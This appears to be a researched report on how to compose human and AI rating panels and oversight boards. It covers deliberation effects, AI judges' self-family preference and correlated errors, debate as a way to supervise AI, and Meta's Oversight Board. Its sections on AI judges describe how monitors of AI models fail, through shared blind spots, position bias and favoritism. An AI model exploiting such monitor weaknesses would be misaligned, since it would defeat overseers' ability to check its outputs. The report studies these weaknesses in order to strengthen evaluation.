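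A group can get a question wrong even when the answer is checkable, if most people are drawn to the same wrong answer. In experiments in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, groups often erred on questions that could be solved by logic but suggested a compelling false answer. Participants who initially admitted they were unsure learned more from the others than those who were confidently wrong. A chatbot's fluent but mistaken explanation could mislead a panel in the same way, so raters should have an "I'm not sure" option.

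The four main experiments can be compared on three conditions:

| Groups | Membership | Joint decision | Checkable answer | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado citizens | Same leaning | Yes | No | More extreme and more alike |
| Mock juries | Not sorted by leaning | Yes | No | Higher awards, more extreme ratings |
| Deliberative Polls | Random mix | No | No | No routine polarization |
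| Party groups estimating facts | Same party | No | Yes | More accurate, closer to the other party |

The mock juries suggest that a mix of members isn't enough to prevent a shift, and the party groups show that like-minded members don't always move further from other groups. Both kinds of group that became more extreme had to reach a joint decision, and the other two kinds didn't. The joint decision is therefore a plausible cause, but four experiments can't confirm it, since the Deliberative Polls also had briefing papers and moderators. A developer who wants discussion can adopt all these safeguards without knowing which one helps most.

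### Panels that agree internally and drift apart

Rating an AI's answer usually involves facts, standards and taste together. It is more like scientific peer review than political debate. In peer review, several reviewers score the same paper or grant proposal, read one another's comments and then discuss the work.

Panel members' scores usually converge when they discuss. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) followed 1,544 papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. The standard deviation of each paper's scores started at about 1.1 on a six-point scale and fell by about a fifth during the discussion period. The average score hardly changed, which suggests there was no general shift, although increases for some papers could have canceled out decreases for others.

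Convergence makes a panel look more reliable, but a second panel might have reached a different judgment. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and others in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between reviewers from different pairs. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) summarizes three experiments with grant proposals in which different panels agreed with one another less after discussion than individual reviewers had before it.

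A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that half the variation in single reviewers' scores comes from real differences between proposals and half from the reviewers themselves. Two reviewers' scores then have a correlation of 0.5. Two separate panels of three now judge the same proposals:

| How each panel reaches its score | Agreement within the panel | Correlation between the two panels |
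|---|---|---|
| It averages three separate scores | Partial | 0.75 |
| Members discuss and all move to their average | Complete | 0.75 |
| Members discuss and all adopt one member's score | Complete | 0.50 |
| They adopt one member's score, and the discussion adds a slant of its own | Complete | 0.40 |

Averaging three scores cuts the variation due to reviewers to a third, so the correlation is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. A panel that adopts one person's view loses this benefit. In the last row, the discussion also adds random variation half as large as a single reviewer's, so the correlation is 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.40.

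Someone who sees only one panel cannot tell the last three rows apart. High agreement after discussion is therefore no evidence of quality, and a developer should measure agreement on the scores raters gave before discussion. The model also shows why the grant experiments are worrying. Panels should easily have beaten the single reviewers they were compared with, because averaging three scores should alone have raised the correlation to 0.75.

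Reviewers may also respond more to criticism than to praise. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which reviewers saw scores from fictitious colleagues. Reviewers who started with high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who started with low scores raised them 24% of the time. This resembles the mock juries' asymmetry, but it can't be universal, since average scores at ICML barely moved.

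### Whether the purpose calls for discussion

If a panel is meant to report a community's views, discussion can change the views the developer is trying to measure. A community that splits 60–40 on an answer might appear to split 90–10 after the panel talks for an hour. The developer should report the scores members gave privately before the discussion, and treat any later change as a separate finding about what people think after hearing the arguments.

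When raters apply company policy, they should take their questions to whoever wrote the policy. If they settle hard cases among themselves, each panel may form its own reading of the rules, and the developer will see only that the panel's members agree.

Discussion is more likely to help when the panel is judging a fact. Physicians who imagined different patients can quickly discover this, and one who overlooked a drug interaction can correct her score. Discussion is less likely to help when the experts have lasting disagreements about what good care is. It may still reveal that this is why their scores differ, which is useful even if nobody changes a score.

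When a panel decides on the public's behalf, discussion can also make its decisions more acceptable. In the survey experiment *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, people saw lay juries that moderate online content as more legitimate when the members could discuss the case. The pattern was much the same across the political spectrum. This does not show whether discussion improves the juries' decisions.

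### Private scores first, then only the disputed items

Whatever the purpose, each rater should record a private score and a short reason before seeing anyone else's. This takes little extra time and preserves a judgment that nobody else has influenced. The drawback is that people may feel committed to a score they have written down, so discussion may correct fewer mistakes.

Discussing every answer takes a lot of time. Suppose three raters each spend two minutes on each of 1,000 answers, for 100 hours of work. If all three also discussed each answer for ten minutes, that would add 500 hours. If they agree on 75% of answers, as the clinicians at Spring Health did, and discuss only the rest, the extra work falls to 125 hours.

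The risk is that nobody reexamines the answers where everyone made the same mistake. Discussing a random 5% of the unanimous answers as well would add about 19 hours. Giving that sample to a different panel or a specialist would be a better check on convincing false answers, because the original raters may only reassure one another.

Developers should also pay for discussion time and expect everyone to contribute, because the outcome of a voluntary discussion depends partly on who joins in. Stelmakh and colleagues note that reviewers at another machine learning conference posted a comment in only 30% of the cases where they could have.

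### Names, votes and status

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether reviewers should know each other's identities when they discuss a paper. At UAI 2022, an AI conference, they randomly assigned papers and reviewers to named or anonymous discussion, with 289 reviewers in each condition. Authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other throughout.

When reviewers could see one another's names, final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores. The evidence is modest (p = 0.04), and the study tested several other outcomes, so this could be chance. Anonymity did no visible harm. Anonymous reviewers were just as polite and posted about 10% more comments, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Surprisingly, the increase came from senior reviewers, while junior reviewers posted equally often in both conditions.

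When discussion is anonymous, raters can't tell whether a comment comes from someone with special knowledge. A developer can address this by showing only the relevant qualification, such as "pharmacist". It should hide party labels in particular. The researcher Douglas Guilbeault warns in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that even adding political symbols to a conversation can make polarization much more likely.

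Like names, a show of hands halfway through a discussion can put pressure on raters, because everyone sees which side is winning and later speakers may go along with it. Raters can instead discuss their reasons openly and give their final scores in private. Carelessness is then harder to notice, because nobody has to defend a final score to colleagues. Requiring a written reason for the final score, visible only to the developer, mostly solves this problem.

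Some members may still go unheard when names are hidden. Sunstein cites evidence that mixed groups give the least weight to low-status members, and he argues that such people sometimes need to talk among themselves first to develop their views. A developer could let nurses discuss an answer separately before they join a panel of doctors. But this takes another meeting, and the nurses may polarize during it. The Deliberative Polls show that mixed groups don't always defer to their advantaged members, so before adding separate meetings, it makes sense to try having a moderator invite quieter members to speak.

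### The first speaker and the lone dissenter

Earlier laboratory studies found that the first proposal made in a group strongly predicts the final decision. In some of them, however, people chose when to speak, and those who speak first may also be more forceful. To separate the effect of speaking first from that of forcefulness, Stelmakh and colleagues randomly divided papers at ICML into two groups. They asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion of each paper in the first group, and the reviewer with the lowest score to do so in the second. Reviewers often complied, and openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

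The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% of those in the second. If the first speaker had undue influence, the first group should have had the higher rate. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 8 percentage points in favor of the second group to 1 point in favor of the first. A large advantage for the first speaker's side is therefore unlikely.

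All the reviewers had already submitted written reviews and could read one another's, and the result may depend on this. In a live meeting where nobody has committed to a view, the first speaker could have more influence. Choosing the first speaker at random takes no extra effort, and showing everyone's written reasons at the same time removes much of that person's advantage.

A rater who disagrees with the rest of the panel may give in to it. In experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951, people sometimes agreed with a group's plainly wrong answer even though they could see it was wrong. They did so much less often when they had a single ally.

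A three-person panel can't provide that ally, because two dissenters would be the majority. A developer would need at least five members. Using five from the start takes two-thirds more ratings, but the developer could instead add two raters only where the first three disagree. If they disagree on 250 of 1,000 answers, this adds 500 ratings to the original 3,000, an increase of about 17%.

The developer should draw the two newcomers at random, because choosing people who side with the dissenter would rig the vote. If a third of the pool shares the dissenter's view, there is a 56% chance that at least one newcomer will agree with her. A cheaper option is to have a moderator read out the dissenter's written reason without naming her and ask the others to respond to it. The others would then hear her argument, but she would still be just as outnumbered.

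### Several small groups, and a record of both rounds

With enough raters, a developer can also get some of the benefits of discussion without letting one conversation decide the result, by splitting the raters into small groups and averaging the groups' answers. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which a large crowd answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then split into groups of five and discussed some of the questions for a minute each. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports that, in several settings, the average of answers agreed on by small groups has been more accurate than the average from a large independent crowd. It adds that researchers still don't understand well why consensus sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

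For a developer with 15 raters on an important test item, this finding favors splitting them into five groups of three over having all 15 discuss it together. The number of ratings is the same, and if one group judges badly, averaging its judgment with the other four reduces the error. But with only three raters, there is just one group and no other judgment to average with. The finding also comes from questions with known answers, so it may not apply to judgments about what a chatbot should be allowed to do.

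The researchers in Stafford's account also kept useful records of each person's first answer, the group's consensus and each person's revised answer. Appeals courts publish only the equivalent of the consensus. If a rater first scores an answer's harm at 3, joins a consensus of 8 and then privately gives it a 4, she went along with the group without being persuaded. If her revised score is 8, she probably changed her mind.

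Keeping all three requires one more rating per person on each item they discuss, and a little storage. The developer should decide in advance which of them will train or test the model, or it may be tempted to pick whichever round gives the result it prefers. Three revised scores of 8 from one conversation are also weaker evidence than three first scores of 8 from people who had never spoken to each other.

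## Adding AI judges to a panel

Language models now fill some or all of the seats on many rating panels, partly because of cost. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of an open-weight model checked 200 solutions to competition math problems step by step, then discussed the errors they found. This cost $12.35, or about six cents a solution. A model's written working for one such problem can run to 13,000 tokens, very roughly 10,000 words, and paying experts to read thousands of such solutions is rarely practical.

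AI judges also change which composition effects a developer has to worry about. Every AI judge can rate every item, so nobody has to decide which judge gets which item, and assignment effects disappear. Counting effects remain, and panel effects arise only if the judges read one another's verdicts.

The attributes that matter when balancing AI judges on a panel are their model family (models that one developer builds from a common design and similar training data), their prompt, and the human data they draw on, since AI judges have no party or profession.

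### Prompts and human data

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the judge. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked 18 language models whether news headlines were genuine or altered. The models did best when asked how likely a headline was to be true, and significantly worse when asked how likely it was to be fake. Jha changed only the format of one judge's score, from a structured record to a bare digit, and the scores from the two formats matched on 47% of items.

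Jha also found that three AI judges each agreed more with lay raters than with experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that developers typically train open-weight models on the preferences of paid crowd workers, but Jha could not test this. Developers who report that their judge "agrees with humans" should therefore specify whether those humans were lay raters or experts.

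An AI judge gets some of its values from the people who wrote its pretraining text, as well as from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports consistent differences between the values rewarded by reward models built on Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data. Because these differences start in pretraining, a better-balanced panel of raters may not remove them.

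### Separating family preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favor answers from their own model family. The study used four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, once in each order, for 9,312 judgments. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the comparison counted as a tie. No judge saw answers it had written.

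The obvious test is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that test, Qwen's judge looks heavily biased (62.0% against 46.0%) and Yi's looks neutral. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so the test mixes favoritism with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference |
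|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

(Llama's last figure differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) Yi's judge gave Yi's answers about half the available support, but the other judges gave them only 42%, so a nearly even split can still reflect favoritism.

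Quality could still explain some of the preference if each judge detected real strengths that the others missed. Awuni and colleagues checked this against blind verdicts from two human researchers, and the preference did not shrink. But the two researchers agreed on only two-thirds of the comparisons, so they could have missed small differences in quality. Familiarity is a more promising explanation. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity is the cause, since good writing might also be easier for a judge to predict.

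AI judges can favor models from outside their own family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how this happens on questions with a right answer. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. Judges therefore inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, often by more when the model came from the same developer.

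### How often the winner changes

Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each model family as their reference. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the reference. Using only Qwen's judge changed 22.1% of outcomes, and using only Gemma's judge changed 58.3%. Removing one family from the reference panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

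Some of these changes would occur even with unbiased judges, because one judge is noisier than four. The Gemma figure in particular is weak evidence about family preference, because Gemma's judge picked a different winner 78.8% of the time when the two answers swapped places. A judge whose choices were only noisy would do so at most half the time, so the order must have influenced Gemma's choices. A judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time would be expected to reverse about as often.

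All four families are several generations old, and newer judges may have weaker or stronger preferences. Awuni and colleagues recommend five checks that apply to any panel of AI judges comparing pairs of answers:

1. Measure family preference by comparing different judges on the same family's answers.
2. Don't let one candidate's family dominate the panel.
3. Present every pair in both orders and report how often the winner changes. A rate above 50% is a warning that the judge is following position.
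4. Record how predictable each judge finds each answer, since a large gap in favor of its own family suggests that familiarity may be affecting the verdicts.
5. Report how the results change when the panel's make-up changes, preferably against a panel balanced by family.

### Nine judges worth about two

Balancing families limits favoritism, but it adds less independence than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human raters had chosen. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

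*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of extra judges can bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

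Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. The judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Part of this result probably arises because AI judges were counted as wrong whenever they disagreed with most people, even if they shared a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset. This comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because a mistake that most of them shared would count as the right answer.

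Better models may still make the same errors as each other. Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, two AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

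Shared errors are most dangerous when a developer sends only disputed items to people. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models true claims and altered versions of them. All three models accepted the same false claim 18 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a name had been swapped, and three times as often when a number had been changed. Giving the models a trusted reference text eliminated these unanimous mistakes. For checkable claims, a developer may gain more by supplying evidence than by adding judges.

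Extra copies of a model help with some tasks. In Wang and colleagues' test, the best of three copies of one model scored 69.3 out of 100 at finding faulty steps, and the three reached 82.3 after discussion. Panels that mixed models scored between 80 and 84. The main difficulty in this task is noticing errors, and three passes by one model miss different ones. Pooling every error that any copy flagged produced most of the gain, while majority voting did badly because the copies seldom flagged exactly the same step. So repeated sampling can correct oversights, but it is much less likely to correct a mistaken belief that every copy holds. Three or four judges were enough, and changing the model that chaired the discussion changed scores by about three points.

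### Debate before human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who hear arguments and then confer. Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI on questions too hard for the supervisor. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

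In this study, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about little-known science and technology. Judges answered before and after each debate and rated their confidence. About half of the 507 human participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Instead of a debate, one group heard a single AI adviser argue for one answer. Others discussed the question after the debate, either with people or with two AI models that each argued one side.

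| Human judges | Correct at first | After the debate or adviser | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, no debate | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

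The gains from judging alone and from the two kinds of voting are unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the voting gain came from the debate. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterward from people who had judged alone or before a discussion, and 61.3% of those people had already judged correctly after the debate. Voting added about 1 percentage point, and weighting the votes by confidence added about 4.

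AI judges did not consistently benefit from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little to learn from the debates.

Carro and colleagues prompted each judge on the AI panels to hold a correct or a mistaken belief. Beliefs split two to one on panels of three and four to three on panels of seven, with the correct belief in the majority half the time. Some panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five models.

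On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring consensus raised the minority's rate to 53.8% and lowered the majority's to 5.1%. It also lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that began with a correct majority often ended up wrong.

Discussion raised the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

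Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any rule for combining votes. The choice of rule and the panel's make-up mattered more. But this test put larger panels at a disadvantage, because half of them had a mistaken majority by design. Kohli's calculation is a better reason to doubt that extra AI judges are worth their cost.

### Conformity without a cost to dissent

An outnumbered AI judge switches sides more often than the judges in the majority, much as a Democratic appointee casts fewer liberal votes when sitting with two Republican appointees. Having to issue one joint ruling seems to strengthen the effect in both settings. Part of the increase on AI panels is arithmetic, because a panel split two to one needs only one judge to switch to agree on the majority's view, but two to agree on the minority's.

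The AI judges gave way for different reasons than appeals judges do. An appeals judge who dissents has to put in extra effort and loses goodwill. Neither applied to the AI judges, and when the panel didn't need consensus, each could keep its answer. They may have responded to the balance of arguments in the transcript, which had two on one side and one on the other. Their prompts also instructed them to hold the assigned belief but revise it if they met strong enough reasons. Such a belief is a poor substitute for a leaning that a judge has held for years.

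Discussion also did not reliably move the AI judges toward the correct answer. On three-judge panels of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a mistaken one 17.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On seven-judge panels of different models, they abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%. It is therefore safer to collect separate votes from copies of one model, and to use different models if the judges will discuss their answers. Unlike a court, a developer can also run the same AI panel with and without discussion and compare the verdicts.

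### When people add something the AI judges lack

A mixed panel gains independence when people and AI judges make different mistakes. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with a statistic that is near 1 when two judges get the same items wrong. It averaged 0.86 between AI models, 0.39 between people, and 0.55 in mixed groups. They then compared groups of eight on the altered headlines:

| Group | Simple average | Weights learned for each type of headline |
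|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% correct | 74.9% correct |
| Strongest AI models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and the strongest AI models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Mixing helped by about 2 points with a simple average and 6 with learned weights. Learning the weights requires items with known answers, which a developer may not have.

Medical diagnosis shows the same pattern. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses that physicians and five AI models had made separately for 2,133 written cases. Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician's diagnoses to any model's improved the results. When a model missed the right diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses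 that a physician would catch.

A rough calculation shows why a few people can be worth more than many extra models. Suppose all judges are equally accurate, the errors of any two AI judges have a correlation of 0.4, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.15:

| Panel | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|
| 5 AI judges | 1.9 |
| 10 AI judges | 2.2 |
| 3 AI judges and 2 people | 2.6 |

Adding people to a panel of AI judges makes the panel's errors more independent only if the people judge before seeing the AI verdicts, since otherwise they may copy the AI judges' mistakes. Their votes also have to be able to change the result. If nine AI judges make the same mistake, they will outvote two people, so the developer should give the AI judges a smaller combined weight, perhaps two or three votes in all. The people also need to know enough about the task. A lay rater who guesses at drug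 interactions makes different mistakes from an AI judge, but adds mostly noise.

All of this assumes that the question has a right answer. If the panel is meant to report a community's views, an AI judge's vote can at most predict what members would say, because the AI is not a member. For factual questions, a developer can check what human judges add by having them judge a random sample of the items on which the AI judges all agreed, then comparing both sets of verdicts with a trusted source. If the human judges catch few of the AI judges' shared mistakes, the developer needs better evidence or different experts.

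## Seating a standing oversight board

Each seat on a standing board matters more than a place in a pool of raters. If a developer replaces one of 100 raters, the average rating can move by at most a hundredth of the scale. A board may have only 20 members, who serve for years, confer on each case and issue one ruling in the board's name. The company whose decisions they review often appoints and pays them.

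In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett found only limited research on how to design such boards in practice. Most arguments therefore rely on analogies with courts or on the experience of existing boards. Meta's Oversight Board is the longest-running of these.

### Who sits on Meta's board and who chooses them

In *Capturing Feedback*, which explains the board's design, Facebook (now Meta) planned for about 40 members, and for at least 11 so that two panels of five could sit at once. In July 2026 the board had 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026). If panels are random, any two members of a 20-person board sit together on about 5% of cases, compared with 1.3% on a board of 40. If boards resemble appeals courts, where larger circuits see more dissents, members of a smaller board have more reason to avoid open disagreement.

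Many of the people Facebook consulted warned that "the board is not a parliament" and that members shouldn't advocate for a constituency. Facebook accepted that no board could represent billions of users, and looked for people able to consider a wide range of views. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) require members from each of seven world regions but set no other firm rule about the overall mix, such as a quota for politics or profession.

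Facebook picked the first co-chairs, who then chose the other original members jointly with the company. Now a committee of members screens candidates, the whole board votes on them, and trustees chosen by Meta make the appointments. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, and they automatically renew anyone who has fulfilled their contract and wants to stay.

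Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust that pays the members. Its grants to the trust are irrevocable, and it promised at least six years of funding upfront. Meta decides on later funding after reading the trust's reports, and the board has since announced additional money. Individual members don't have to please Meta to keep their seats, but the board as a whole depends on Meta for continued funding.

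### How five members decide for twenty

The bylaws and the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) describe how a standard case proceeds:

1. A rotating committee of members picks the case from a shortlist. Meta's lawyers can first strike out ineligible cases, such as those that could expose someone to criminal liability.
2. The board's software forms a panel of five, at random as far as members' availability allows. At least one must come from the region the content mainly affects, and the panel must include more than one gender.
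3. The panel confers in private and aims for consensus, but a majority is enough. Nobody may abstain. The member who has gone longest without presiding leads the discussion.
4. The presiding member, or a colleague on the panel, drafts the decision. If the panel couldn't agree, the draft includes the dissenting views.
5. Every board member can comment on the draft, and a majority of the board can send the case to a new panel.

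The guaranteed regional seat makes a large difference. If three of the 20 members come from a region, purely random five-member panels would leave out all three 40% of the time. If only one member does, random panels would leave her out 75% of the time. But the guarantee also concentrates influence. A region's only member has to sit on every case from her region, while the average member sits on a quarter of all cases. If she is unusually strict, the assignment rule itself gives posts from her region stricter panels. The other four panelists may also rely on her for local context, though the panel can consult outside experts.

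No rule balances panels by viewpoint. Suppose that six of the 20 members are much more protective of speech than the rest. Ignoring the regional and gender rules, random panels would look like this:

| Speech-protective members on the panel | Share of panels |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| One | 39% |
| Two | 35% |
| Three or more | 13% |

A view that 30% of the board holds would have a majority on the panel in about one case in eight. Review by the full board guards against this, because the other 14 members can demand a new panel. They may not need to, since a panel that expects to lose such a vote has a reason to write something the 14 will accept. Kim similarly found that judges respond to the leaning of their wider circuit.

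Urgent cases don't have this protection, because the panel decides an expedited case without a vote of the full board. The co-chairs choose who hears it. They use a panel that is already sitting if they can, or form a new one based on availability, expertise and experience. A panel also decides without a full-board vote when Meta has already reversed its original decision, but there is less to argue about in those cases, so the expedited ones are a better place to start looking for effects of panel composition on this board.

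### Why outsiders can't test it for panel effects

The Oversight Board withholds panelists' names from its published decisions to protect their safety, and its members have promised to speak about cases only through joint statements. When a panel splits, readers learn the arguments but not who made them. In 2021, for example, the board upheld the removal of a Dutch video showing people in blackface as Zwarte Piet, and reported that "a minority" disagreed. So researchers can't use the published record to compare how the same member votes beside different colleagues, which is the comparison that revealed panel effects in courts.

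The board's published record doesn't readily show how often members disagree. The bylaws don't require annual reports to include a count of divided decisions. A reader could count the decisions that mention a minority, but the count would be hard to interpret. If each of five members independently favored removing a post with probability 0.8, the panel would split 67% of the time. A much lower rate of published disagreement could mean that members think alike, or that outvoted members give way before anyone writes the draft.

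The Oversight Board itself may have better records of its members' votes. Facebook's *A Privacy-Protected Way to Refer Cases to the Oversight Board* (2020) describes software in which members deliberate, vote and write decisions. If the software stores each member's votes, the board could share them with researchers, with code numbers in place of names.

Even then, there would be too few cases. In Sunstein and colleagues' data, the influence of fellow judges raised Republican appointees' liberal votes from 30% to 44%. If the six speech-protective members were influenced as strongly, detecting the shift would take roughly 190 votes by members who are the only one of the six on their panel, and as many by members whose side has a majority. Random panels would produce about 39 of the lone votes per 100 cases, so the study would need around 490 cases. The board has issued a little over 200 decisions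 in total.

Outsiders can make a weaker comparison when a region has only one member. She probably sat on every standard case from that region, so they can compare decisions on its cases before and after someone replaces her. But each region supplies few cases, and Meta's policies change in the meantime, so only a very large shift would stand out.

### What its members advise AI companies

The Oversight Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, Bell (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Its pitch to AI companies is mainly about design, which was the theme of its open letter in October 2026. Nossel had discussed the same subject a few weeks earlier in *Tying Tech to the Mast*.

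Two other members give a specific list. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend a body with these features:

- funding that the company can't take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- control over its own membership, drawn from around the world
- standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law
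- published decisions with reasons, and a public response from the company even to advice that isn't binding

They apply the list to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints a majority of the company's directors. They call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement isn't public, that trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it. Compared with their own board, the trust has much more power over its company, and outsiders can see much less of what it does. Nossel argues in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the "constitution" of principles Anthropic has written for its model Claude needs an outside body to oversee it.

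Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in the model they recommend, though they concede that the board is "far from perfect". By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its 300-plus recommendations in whole or in part, but that figure doesn't show whether the ones Meta rejected were the important ones. Yoshino and Lemos also want oversight bodies to be open about how they reach decisions, which is hard to reconcile with secret panels. Apart from global membership, their list deals with protecting members from the company, and it offers little guidance on which views or professions to combine on a panel.

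A well-protected board can still have no say in the largest decisions. Meta didn't consult its Oversight Board before overhauling its content policies in January 2025, and a co-chair called the changes a surprise. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* describes the reaction. A board's mix of members can affect only the questions that reach it. Partly for this reason, a founding member of Meta's board, writing in Just Security, wants several kinds of overseer at once, including civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and user councils.

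### Geography, expertise and independence elsewhere

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has 40 members who summarize research for governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating the panel's experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. More government involvement can make a panel's findings more acceptable to the countries that have to act on them, but it can also undermine the panel's scientific credibility.

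The UN's rules for its 40-member panel allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so the members must come from at least 20 countries. No company can hold more than two seats, but the rule doesn't limit the industry's total. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, even though governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies. Those four can't outvote the other 36, but they may know things about frontier models that the others don't, which could give them influence. On appeals courts, generalists moved toward the specialists they sat with.

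The resolution that created the AI panel also leaves open how the panel will set its procedures. At the UN's climate panel, a plenary of governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest and decision-making. Until the AI panel has comparable rules, nobody can tell what will happen to a member who disagrees with a draft.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises regulators and can alert them to risks from general-purpose models. The European Commission selects the members for their expertise and must ensure fair representation by gender and geography. Unlike the UN, the EU requires every member to be independent of all AI providers. This rule excludes people with ties to providers, who hold four of the UN's seats, along with whatever inside knowledge they would bring.

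Google's attempt in 2019 shows the risk of choosing members by viewpoint. In March of that year, it announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics that included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her positions on transgender rights and immigration. One other member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council less than two weeks after announcing it. Google had picked the members alone, so critics could treat James's appointment as an endorsement of her views, and Google had no published rule for which viewpoints deserved a seat that it could cite in response. The council never advised on anything, so the episode isn't evidence about whether a politically mixed board gives better advice.

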